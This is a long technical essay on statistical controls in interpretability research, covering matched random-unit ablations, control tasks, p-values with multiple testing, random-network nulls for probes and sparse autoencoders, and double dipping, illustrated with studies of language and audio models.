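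In another test, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and the same type of matrix, and the models again scored zero. This shows that an ordinary neighbour cannot substitute for a keystone neuron. The test does not control for location, because the keystone neurons are also missing here. A control for location would remove the neighbours and keep the keystone neurons.

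### Activity and weight norm

Zero ablation changes the activations of very active units more than those of less active ones, which can make very active units look important whatever they respond to. Many selection methods favour active units, so controls drawn evenly from the same layers will usually be less active than the tested set.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, dealt with this problem in audio-language models, which accept both speech and text. They played the models recordings of people describing a picture and asked whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. Using recordings that the model had classified correctly and confidently, they compared how often each neuron's activation was positive for the two groups of speakers. They then selected the 0.5% of neurons in the model's MLP blocks with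 the largest differences in favour of healthy speakers, and the 0.5% with the largest differences in favour of impaired speakers.

If the "healthy" neurons push the model towards the answer "healthy", removing them should make it answer "impaired" more often. With these neurons removed, one model, Kimi-Audio, misclassified 88% of the healthy speakers it had previously classified correctly, compared with 16% when random neurons were removed. Across five models, Zhao and colleagues tested 24 such sets of neurons, each against 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. Seven of the 24 had a significantly larger effect than their controls, in the predicted direction.

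For the eight sets with the strongest effects, a further 20 controls came from neurons with similar activity, matched on both average activation and the share of positions at which a neuron was active. Six of the eight, including the four strongest, still had significantly larger effects than these controls, so the neurons' level of activity does not explain the damage for those six.

Matching should rule out other explanations but leave the claimed property free to vary. Zhao and colleagues matched overall activity without using the speakers' diagnoses. If they had also required each control neuron to respond more to healthy speakers, to the same degree as the tested neurons, the controls would have shared the property under test, and a small difference between the two sets would have been uninformative.

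An activity-matched control is harder to specify for the keystone neurons, because Ji and colleagues define them by their high activity. No neurons outside the set are equally active on all four prompts. But a researcher could test part of the claim by removing neurons that are just as active on one or two of the prompts and less active on the rest. If removing them did little damage, that would support the idea that activity across many tasks is what makes a neuron a keystone.

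Instead, Ji and colleagues used weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights belonging to a neuron. Large weights can make a neuron influential regardless of its function. The control removed the neurons with the highest norms, in the same number as the keystone neurons:

| Model and neurons removed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
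| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Highest norm | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none | 75.7% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 63.2% |
| Highest norm | 45.2% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 20.0% |

This control removes the neurons with the largest weights, whereas a matched control would usually remove neurons whose weights resemble those of the tested set. It is probably stricter than a matched control, because no set of the same size has a larger total norm. Removing the keystone neurons still did more damage in both models, but the margin in Qwen was much smaller than the comparison with random neurons suggests. In Qwen, removing high-norm neurons eliminated 64 of the 74.8 points in mathematics.

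### Distance moved by the ablation

Activity matching works well when researchers set units to zero, because a unit's usual activation then equals how far the ablation moves it. With other replacement values, the activation and the size of the change can differ. For instance, the unit stuck at 10 in the earlier example is very active, but mean ablation hardly moves it.

The problem is sharpest when a method selects units by the same difference that the ablation later erases. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons whose activations in one language are unlike those in others. For each neuron and each pair of languages, it measures the overlap between two distributions,

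S = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv,

where p₁(v) and p₂(v) are the densities of activation value v in the two languages. S is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron belongs to French if its French distribution has little overlap with that of any other language. To ablate it, the study replaces its activation with its average over the other languages.

A low overlap usually means that this average is far from the neuron's normal value in French, so the selection favours neurons whose activations the ablation will change a lot. Random neurons respond similarly to every language, so ablation would barely change their activations. An ordinary random control would therefore compare large changes in activation with small ones.

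To correct for this, the study drew random neurons with the same number in each layer and moved each one as far as the selected neuron it was paired with, measured in standard deviations. The distances were between 1.6 and 2.2. The table shows the average rise in prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Neurons moved | Rise for the target language | Rise for the other languages |
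|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random, moved equally far | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Removing random neurons had only about 1% of the effect and did not affect the target language more than other languages. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the contrast for the target language was similar, at 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the random ones. The study used only three random draws, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

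Even if every neuron is changed by two standard deviations, a difference between the selected and random neurons could still be due to the size of the change. Two standard deviations is 0.2 for a neuron whose standard deviation is 0.1, and 10 for one whose standard deviation is 5. The effect on the next layer also depends on the neuron's outgoing weights, so the selected neurons may affect it more because they vary more or have larger outgoing weights. Matching the size of the change in the whole layer's output would exclude this explanation.

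### A task that should survive

Even well-matched control sets cannot show that units are specialised without a second kind of control, a task that the network should still perform well after those units are removed.

Zhao and colleagues used prediction of the speaker's gender as a control task. If removing the "healthy" or "impaired" neurons disrupted the model's processing of speech in general, its gender predictions should suffer too. Removing the four strongest sets did not change these predictions, and the underlying scores mostly stayed within the range produced by removing random sets. Zhao and colleagues also selected neurons for gender in the same way, and removing those strongly affected the gender predictions. Without this check, the predictions might have stayed the same only because the gender task was too easy for any ablation of that size to disturb.

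The gender task does not show what the neurons contribute to the judgement of impairment. A model may answer "impaired" more often because it can no longer tell impaired speakers from healthy ones, or because it has become more likely to give that answer for everyone. Zhao and colleagues distinguished these explanations using AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen impaired speaker a higher impairment score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the speakers, so it does not change if every score rises equally.

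AUC barely changed for two of the four strongest sets, and fell by 0.040 and 0.059 for the other two. A uniform shift across all recordings accounted for 61% to 91% of the change in the scores. The neurons therefore mainly affect which answer the model tends to give, and have much less effect on how well it ranks speakers by impairment. A separate classifier trained to detect impairment also did nearly as well with random neurons as with the selected ones, so the information is spread widely through the model.

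The choice of control task can change how a set of neurons is labelled. In the 2026 audit by Wu and colleagues, removing "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compared seven languages, including Japanese. Ablating the neurons it assigned to Chinese alone raised prediction error on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01, but ablating 232 neurons it assigned to both Chinese and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. Someone who tested those 232 neurons only against English would have called them Chinese neurons. The two studies used different methods, so this does not prove that Wu and colleagues' neurons also serve Japanese, but their comparison could not have shown whether they do.

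A good control task is one that should also fail if a rival explanation is correct. Japanese is a better control than English for the claim that neurons are specific to Chinese, because it shares many characters with Chinese. Arithmetic would be a weak control, since most explanations predict that it will survive.

Ji and colleagues make the opposite kind of claim, that keystone neurons serve every task, so a task that survived their removal would be evidence against it. In their own measurements, text prediction nearly survives. Removing 126 keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after removing random neurons. A model that had lost all its abilities could not predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The general knowledge benchmark also offers four options per question,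 so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the damaged model no longer gives answers in a form the test accepts, which is a serious failure but a narrower one than losing all knowledge.

### Ratios and standard deviations

Even well-chosen controls can mislead if a researcher summarises them badly. Xu's study illustrates this because it reports both the average and the spread of its controls. Xu tested whether similar attention heads carry out the same task in three language models of about the same size (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). One task was the John and Mary test from the work on ablation methods. The candidates for this task were "name-mover" heads, which attend to the name that the model should produce, and "S-Inhibition" heads, which attend to the repeated name that it should avoid. Another task was to continue ordered sequences, for which the candidates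 were "successor" heads.

For each combination of task and model, Xu chose the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern of attention, replaced their outputs with averages and recorded the loss of accuracy. Ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers served as controls. Xu then divided the loss from the chosen heads by the average loss from the controls. The last column below instead takes the difference between the two losses and divides it by the standard deviation of the controls:

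| Heads and model | Loss from chosen heads (points) | Control mean ± standard deviation | Reported ratio | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover, OLMoE | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| S-Inhibition, Pythia | 33 | 4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| S-Inhibition, OLMo | 32 | 6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Name-mover, OLMo | 17 | 9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Successor, Pythia | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
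| Successor, OLMo | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The two measures rank the results differently. The name-mover heads in OLMoE have by far the highest ratio, but by distance they come second to the S-Inhibition heads in Pythia, which also caused almost twice as much damage. The ratio of 34 is large mainly because the control mean happens to be close to zero. With ten draws and a standard deviation of 5.1, the mean has a standard error of 5.1/√10, or about 1.6 points. If the mean had been one standard error higher, at 2.1, the ratio would have been about 9. If it had been one standard error lower, the controls would have slightly improved accuracy and the ratio would have been negative. Across this range, the difference in damage would have stayed between 16 and 19 points.

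A ratio can also make a weak result look strong. Removing the successor heads in Pythia did 1.8 times as much damage as the average control, but the difference of 17 points is only 0.6 standard deviations. The controls ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1, so at least one random set did nearly twice as much damage as the chosen heads. Under Xu's own criteria, a result shows no effect if it is within about one standard deviation of the controls and the ratio is at most 2. The study's summary nevertheless lists these heads among the main causes of Pythia's success on the task.

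Xu first compared each set of heads with one random draw and later with ten, and the change in results shows how unreliable one draw can be. For Pythia's successor heads, removing the single control set lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which gives a ratio of about 11. For OLMo's S-Inhibition heads, removing the single control set raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the ratio infinite, but with ten draws it was 4.8.

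A weakness of distance is that it can be very large for a small effect when the controls hardly vary. On a task whose answer had to be a year later than a given one, removing five chosen heads from OLMoE lowered performance by about 5 points, while removing the controls lowered it by an average of 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The distance is roughly 50 standard deviations. For Pythia, the corresponding drops were 69 and 0.0 points. A report should therefore give the drop in performance and the full list of control drops alongside any summary.

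Xu presents the random controls as an answer to the suspicion that trying several types of head until one has a large effect is fishing for a result, but they only partly answer it. Each comparison tests whether removing one chosen set does more damage than removing random sets, but someone who tests four types of head and reports the best has had four chances to succeed by luck. To allow for this, a fair control could draw random sets in groups of four and keep the most damaging set from each group. Correcting the p-values for four tests would serve the same purpose.

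The result can also depend on what the researcher measures and whether they test for gains as well as losses. In OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition heads left accuracy on the John and Mary test almost unchanged but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. In another task, where Pythia had to recall which of two people lived in which city, removing the five heads that seemed most relevant raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while removing random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. A test for losses alone would have missed this difference between the selected heads and random ones.

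Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model rely mainly on the same type of head to the same extent. The results for S-Inhibition heads in OLMo and name-mover heads in OLMoE support a real difference between those two models on the John and Mary test. The comparisons for successor heads are too noisy to add much evidence. The ten-draw controls also leave out heads that attend to the previous word, and removing this type did the most damage in five of the twelve combinations.

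### How many random sets are enough?

A set that does more damage than all B random sets has a Monte Carlo p-value of 1/(B + 1). With Xu's ten draws, the smallest possible value is 1/11, or 0.09, so even the 69-point loss in Pythia cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 by rank alone. A researcher can obtain a smaller p-value by assuming that the control losses are normally distributed. For Pythia's S-Inhibition heads, a t-test comparing their loss with the ten control losses would then give about 0.005. But ten draws are too few to check this assumption, and control results that range from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1 suggest that it sometimes fails.

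Testing several hypotheses raises the number of draws needed. Holm's correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, and counts nothing as significant if that one fails. The smallest possible p-value must therefore satisfy

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/m, so B ≥ 20m − 1.

With 16 hypotheses, the limit is 0.05/16, or 0.003125, and a researcher needs at least 319 random sets for each.

| Hypotheses | Minimum number of random sets for each |
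|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 4 | 79 |
| 12 | 239 |
| 16 | 319 |

With these minimum numbers of draws, a set that does unusually large damage can still fail the test by chance. Suppose a set does more damage than 99.9% of random sets. With 319 draws and 16 hypotheses, it might have to do more damage than all 319 random sets to pass, which has a probability of 0.999³¹⁹, or about 73%. With 3,199 draws, up to nine random sets can do at least as much damage without the p-value exceeding 0.003125. On average only about three will, so the set passes more than 99% of the time.

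Zhao and colleagues drew 20 random sets for each of their 24 comparisons, so the smallest p-value they could get by rank is 1/21, or 0.048. They report corrected values of 0.002 or less for their four strongest sets. Ranking each set against its own 20 controls cannot produce such values, so they must depend on a further assumption or on pooling controls from different comparisons. For seven sets to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg correction by rank, each would need at least 68 controls.

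Wilam (2026) tested 16 hypotheses in *Calibrated concept profiles*. The study looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, that respond to particular Python constructs. To find the neurons for the *for* loop, it compared each neuron's responses to the word "for" at the start of a loop with its responses to the same word in other uses, such as in a comment. It selected the 5% of neurons (7,373 of 147,456) with the largest standardised differences. For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes what comes next, it then set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

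The comparison used 200 random sets of the same size, more than the other studies used but fewer than the 319 that Holm's method would require for separate claims about all 16 constructs. Even if every selected set had done more damage than all 200 random ones, each p-value would have been 1/201, or about 0.005, and none would have passed. Under the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method, results with that minimum p-value would have passed if at least two constructs had reached it.

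Wilam instead tested the constructs as a group. If the selected neurons were no more important than random ones, removing them should do more damage than removing an average random set for about half of the constructs. At the end of the main training phase, it did more damage for 14 of the 16, and the probability of 14 or more by chance is 0.002. The median excess damage was 0.40 nats. For the construct *try*, the excess was 5.95 nats, and the error before removal was only 0.088. The test shows that the selected neurons tend to matter more than random ones, but not that they do for any particular construct. It also treats the constructs as independent, although many share neurons.

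The effects of the random sets were long-tailed (most did little damage but a few did a great deal), so Wilam did not express the results in standard deviations. Suppose 99 random sets each raise the error by 0.1 nats and one raises it by 10. The mean is then about 0.2 and the standard deviation about 1. A tested set that raises the error by 1.0 does more damage than 99 of the 100 random sets, but is only 0.8 standard deviations above their mean. Its rank gives a p-value of 2/101, or about 0.02.

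Too few draws cause the opposite error. Ten draws from this collection would miss the destructive set about 90% of the time. All the controls would then show a rise of exactly 0.1, so their standard deviation would be zero and a tested set with a rise of 0.2 would look infinitely far from chance.

A few unusually important neurons could produce such tails. If removing one particular neuron severely damaged a model, a random set containing 5% of all neurons would include it one time in twenty, and those sets would do far more damage than the rest. The results of Ji and colleagues make this plausible, although they removed keystone neurons together and did not show that any one of them is critical alone. In their study, removing 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy in mathematics from 94.2% to 63.8% but did not affect general knowledge. A single random set cannot show whether such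 a loss is typical or rare.

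## Would the same analysis find specialisation where there is none?

Control sets show whether chosen units differ from other units in the same network. Researchers can also check the analysis by applying it to something that cannot contain what they are looking for. The best-known example is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, with rest periods in between, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

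They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001 without correction for multiple testing, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels. They also smoothed the images, which makes the signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like active regions. After correction, no voxel was significant, even when they raised the allowed error rate from 0.05 to 0.25.

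In a later journal article, Bennett and colleagues argued only that noise will produce false results if researchers run thousands of tests without correction, and that a strict-looking threshold combined with a minimum cluster size is not an adequate substitute. Uncorrected results were common. In 2008, 74% of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* reported corrected results, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did.

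The corrected analysis gave the right answer, so the study did not show that fMRI is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) report that people often misquote it as showing this, partly because its only brain image shows uncorrected results. The original data are lost, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead fish while a checkerboard flashed. They again found clusters before correction and none afterwards.

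### Analysing an untrained network

In AI research, the closest equivalent to the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If an analysis finds the same structure in a random network as in a trained one, that structure is not a product of training. Correcting for multiple tests may not remove such a finding, because a random network's activations do depend on its input and can carry a lot of information about it, whereas the salmon's signal had no real relation to the photographs.

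This matters most for probes, the small classifiers or regressions that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a random network gives each word w a fixed random list of numbers, e_w, and the researcher averages these lists over a film review of n words. If word w occurs c_w times, the average is

h = (1/n) Σ c_w e_w.

A linear probe multiplies h by its own weights v, which gives

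v · h = (1/n) Σ c_w (v · e_w).

The probe therefore assigns each word a score, v · e_w, and averages the scores. It can learn from labelled reviews to give "superb" a high score and "awful" a low one. It will then do better than guessing on new reviews, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Further random layers distort this information but do not necessarily erase it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test. The researcher analyses the trained network and records a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy. They then repeat the analysis on B networks with the same architecture but new random weights, training a new probe on each network's activations. The trained network's rank among the random ones determines the Monte Carlo p-value. Each random network needs its own probe because one fitted to the trained network would fail simply from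 the activations being rearranged.

The paper tried the test on three tasks, each with 100 randomised networks:

| Property the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Well above guessing in every layer | Not distinguishable in any layer |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Differences much larger than against randomised networks | Above them only in the middle layers |
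| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Far above guessing, even from the embeddings | Above them by the final layers |

With 100 random networks, a p-value above 0.05 means that at least five of them did as well as the trained one. The sentiment result is therefore striking, but the experiment used only 1,000 sentences. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe learned up to 768 weights from 900 sentences, so it may have missed information that a better probe would find. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, though not enough to be significant.

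Part of speech is easier to read from a random network because many words nearly always have the same one. A probe that recognises "the" can label it correctly without context. Context matters for words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, and a trained network could provide it by combining information from neighbouring words. *The Dead Salmons* therefore focuses on the trained network's advantage over the random networks rather than over a crude baseline.

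The experiment on places kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before a language model processes it further, and randomised the layers that follow. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the randomised results. The difference is this large in standard deviations mostly because the randomised results varied so little, a problem with this measure that also appeared in the ablation studies. Much of the accuracy of a "map of the world" in the final layer therefore comes from the embeddings.

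### Sparse autoencoders

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find interpretable directions in a layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j, with most z_j equal to zero.

Each d_j is a direction in the layer, and z_j measures how active that direction is for the current input. Researchers call these learned components "latents" and describe each one by inspecting text that activates it. If a latent responds to legal language, for instance, they may conclude that the model has learned a feature for it.

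In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had another language model write a description of each. That model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were those on which the latent was active. The score was the probability that the model ranked a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one.

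In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control version that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared scored near chance. The method can therefore detect a complete lack of consistent structure, but a random network can score well just by representing each word consistently.

The latents in the randomised models did differ from those in the trained models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent active only on "the" has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that many of their latents responded to one or a few particular tokens. A description such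 as "responds to the word 'the'" can be accurate and get a high score, so accuracy alone does not show that the model has learned anything.

One possible explanation is that language already has sparse structure, since any passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. A random weight matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same coefficients. An autoencoder could recover these new directions from the random layer's output. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small artificial examples, but also signs that random networks can add sparse structure of their own. They did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

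Trained and random models do not always give similar results. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for randomised versions of small models, and they cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which automatic scores separated trained from random one-layer models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The similarity may therefore depend on model size and the kind of data. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find more in trained language models than in random ones.

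A later study randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which training could not freely choose the dictionary directions or the patterns that activate them. The restricted versions did nearly as well:

| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
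| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines is only partly random, because training can move each direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) comes from training, which may be enough to learn something useful. The baselines that kept their directions or activation patterns fixed are a stricter comparison.

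Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, where some directions were active much more often than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations accurately even when most of the directions it has learned are wrong.

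### Choosing what to randomise

Full randomisation is only one possible null. *The Dead Salmons* also lists shuffled labels, random rotations, partly trained checkpoints and networks with a single randomised block. Suppose a probe on a trained network reaches 85% accuracy in a task where guessing gives 50%. These invented results show what each comparison would add:

| Comparison | Probe accuracy | What a higher score in the trained network suggests |
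|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 50% | The activations contain information about the property |
| All weights random | 70% | Training made the property easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | 78% | The layers after the embeddings made it easier to read |
| One block random | 81% | That block helps to make it readable |
| Checkpoint from halfway through training | 84% | Later training made it easier to read |
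| Random rotation of the layer | 85% | Nothing, because a linear probe cannot detect the rotation |

A researcher who only shuffled the labels could report an effect of 35 points. A random network also produces 20 of those points, and the trained layers add only 7 to what the embeddings already provide. All three figures are correct, but they support different claims.

The last row shows that a null is useless if it cannot change the statistic. A rotation R turns the activations h into Rh. If the original probe used weights v, a new probe with weights Rv makes the same predictions, because (Rv) · (Rh) = v · h. Rotation is informative when the claim is about individual units. Suppose one unit in a layer of 1,000 has a d′ of 2, no other unit distinguishes the two kinds of input, and all units have independent noise of equal size. A random rotation spreads the difference over the whole layer,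 leaving a typical unit with a d′ of about 2/√1000, or 0.06. The layer no longer has a selective unit, although it carries as much information as before. The BERT study of top sentences used much the same comparison when it found patterns as often for random directions as for units.

"Random weights" can mean several things. Heap and colleagues randomised some models by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and also tested the weights from before training. On several measures, the redrawn weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the pre-training weights did. A trained network might therefore differ from its starting point partly because its weights have grown, which has nothing to do with specialisation. Comparing it with random weights of the same size removes this explanation.

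### Beating a random network, or failing to

*The Dead Salmons* calls its own test a low bar. A trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect, so a significant difference is weak evidence of which learned structure produced it. Suppose a probe for grammatical number ("dog" or "dogs") does better on the trained network. The network may represent number, or it may represent topics well, and some topics may involve more plurals. A random network would do worse in either case, so separating these explanations requires test sentences in which topic and number vary independently.

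Comparison with a random network can be a worthless test of claims about ablation. Suppose a trained network scores 90% on a two-choice task and removing its "grammar units" lowers this to 60%, a loss of 30 points. A random network scores about 50% to begin with, so removing units from it barely lowers its score. The trained network will therefore show a larger loss whichever damaging units the researcher removes. Removing random units from the same trained network is a much better comparison, because its score also starts at 90% and has room to fall.

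A trained network may contain information even if a probe does no better on it than on random networks. If the probe reaches 80% on both, both contain the information, and the result shows only that training did not make it more readable to this probe. *The Dead Salmons* makes this point about the layers of BERT that failed the part-of-speech test. The trained network may also use the information when a random one does not, but a researcher would have to intervene on the network to check.

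The test can also miss a real difference. Suppose training adds 3 points of accuracy, and random networks' results have a standard deviation of 2 points. The trained network is then 1.5 standard deviations above their average, which gives a p-value of about 0.07 if their results follow a bell curve. Drawing 10,000 random networks instead of 100 would make the estimate of this p-value more precise, but would not make the p-value smaller. Using more test sentences would help if much of the variation comes from having few of them. A report should give the size of the difference and its uncertainty, and not treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference.

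### Choosing and measuring on the same data

False findings can also arise when researchers use the same data to choose units and to measure how selective they are. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about this in 2009, calling it "double dipping". In the audit by Wu and colleagues, the same effect made single neurons look more selective on the data used to choose them.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate for units that respond to nothing in particular. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent units, none of which distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A researcher records n sentences of each kind, computes d′ for every unit, and keeps the highest 1%, or 41 units. The measured d′ values vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). The top 1% of a bell curve is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the centre, so the chosen units have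 an average d′ of about

2.67 × √(2/n).

| Sentences of each kind | Average d′ on the sentences used for selection | Expected d′ on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0 |

With 50 sentences of each kind, a test that treated the 41 units as an ordinary sample would put their average about 17 standard errors above zero. More sentences would shrink the false effect and the standard error in the same proportion, so the result would look just as certain with 1,000 of each.

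Correcting for multiple tests makes false positives rarer, but it can further exaggerate the selectivity of units that really are selective. With 50 sentences of each kind and 4,096 units, a unit needs a measured d′ of about 0.84 to pass a one-sided Bonferroni test. A unit with a true d′ of 0.5 can pass only if chance raises its measured d′ to that level, so any such unit that passes will look at least 68% more selective than it is.

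A better remedy is to choose the units with one half of the data and measure them with the other. Bennett and colleagues note that the selection step can then use a lenient threshold, because the second half provides an independent test. The researcher can also swap the halves and average the two results, so every sentence contributes to the measurement. But the halves have to be independent. If "The dog barks" is in one and "The cat barks" is in the other, a unit that responds to "barks" can look selective for grammar in both.

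The same rule applies to any choice that depends on the results, including which layer to report. If 12 layers have equally good probes and independent measurement errors, the highest score will be about 1.6 standard errors too high on average. A fair comparison would also take the highest of the 12 layer scores from each random network.

Shuffled labels can correct for selection in the same way if the researcher repeats the selection after every shuffle. In the grammar example, the 41 units with the highest d′ under shuffled labels would also average about 0.53, so the original result would not stand out. If the researcher selected the units only once, before shuffling, the shuffled averages would centre on zero, and the original 0.53 would look like overwhelming evidence.

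### Prompts, models and training runs

The number of independent observations depends on the claim. Testing a particular model on more questions provides more evidence about whether that model uses certain units to process questions. But if the claim is that a training method produces specialised units, each training run is one observation, however many questions the resulting model answers. Runs with different random starting weights can produce models with different internal structures, and testing one of those models on more questions doesn't show how much they differ.

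Suppose a score for specialisation varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between prompts within a run with a standard deviation of 30. With m runs and n different prompts for each, the standard error of the average is

√(10²/m + 30²/(m × n)).

| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error if every prompt counts as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
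| 1 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

All four designs use 10,000 prompts, but the correct standard error in the last is a tenth of that in the first. Cutting the third design from 500 prompts per run to 100 would leave its standard error still at about 2.3.

Suppose a researcher compares two training methods that produce equally specialised networks, using one run and 10,000 prompts for each. If they treat prompts as independent, any difference above 0.83 points will look significant at the 0.05 level. But the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the researcher would wrongly report a difference between the methods about 95% of the time.

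The same limit applies to the BERT experiments, which compared one trained BERT with 100 random networks. A significant result would apply to that BERT but would not show that training usually has the same effect. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers also report how results vary across random starting points and checkpoints. Korznikov and colleagues based their comparison of descriptions, 0.87 against 0.90, on a single run, so we cannot tell whether the gap is larger than the usual variation between runs. They repeated the other main comparisons with three random starting points. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so with three runs of each kind, a one-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if every result in one group beats every result in the other.

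Prompts may not be independent even when the claim is about one model. Suppose a researcher writes 10 sentence templates and fills each with 100 different nouns. If two prompts from the same template have results that correlate at 0.5, the 1,000 prompts provide only as much information about the average as

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20

independent prompts. Writing more templates would help much more than adding nouns. For a claim about training, a simple safeguard is to reduce each run to one average score and apply the statistical test to those scores. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments on selectivity could support this kind of analysis, because they trained 20 networks for each setting.

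## Do language models contain a specialised language network?

Damage to certain regions of the human brain, mostly on the left side, can severely impair language while leaving arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. Neuroscientists call these regions the language network. They find it with a localiser, a test that compares a person's brain activity when reading sentences and when reading lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same localiser to 18 language models and concluded that specialised language units emerge in them too.

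### What the localiser selects

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded each unit's activation at the last token, compared the two conditions with a Welch t-test, and kept the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words.

Such a rule returns 1% of the units even if none of them distinguishes sentences from non-words. By the earlier formula, units selected by luck alone would have an average d′ of about 2.67 × √(2/240), or 0.24, on the text used to choose them. In a new set of stimuli, the selected units again responded most strongly to sentences, and less to scrambled sentences, arithmetic, computer code and random characters, so luck does not explain the results. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

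The units are therefore selective, but it is less clear what they are selective for. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in grammar and meaning, but also in how common their tokens are. An untrained network might also distinguish the two, so running the localiser on one would show how much of the selectivity comes from training.

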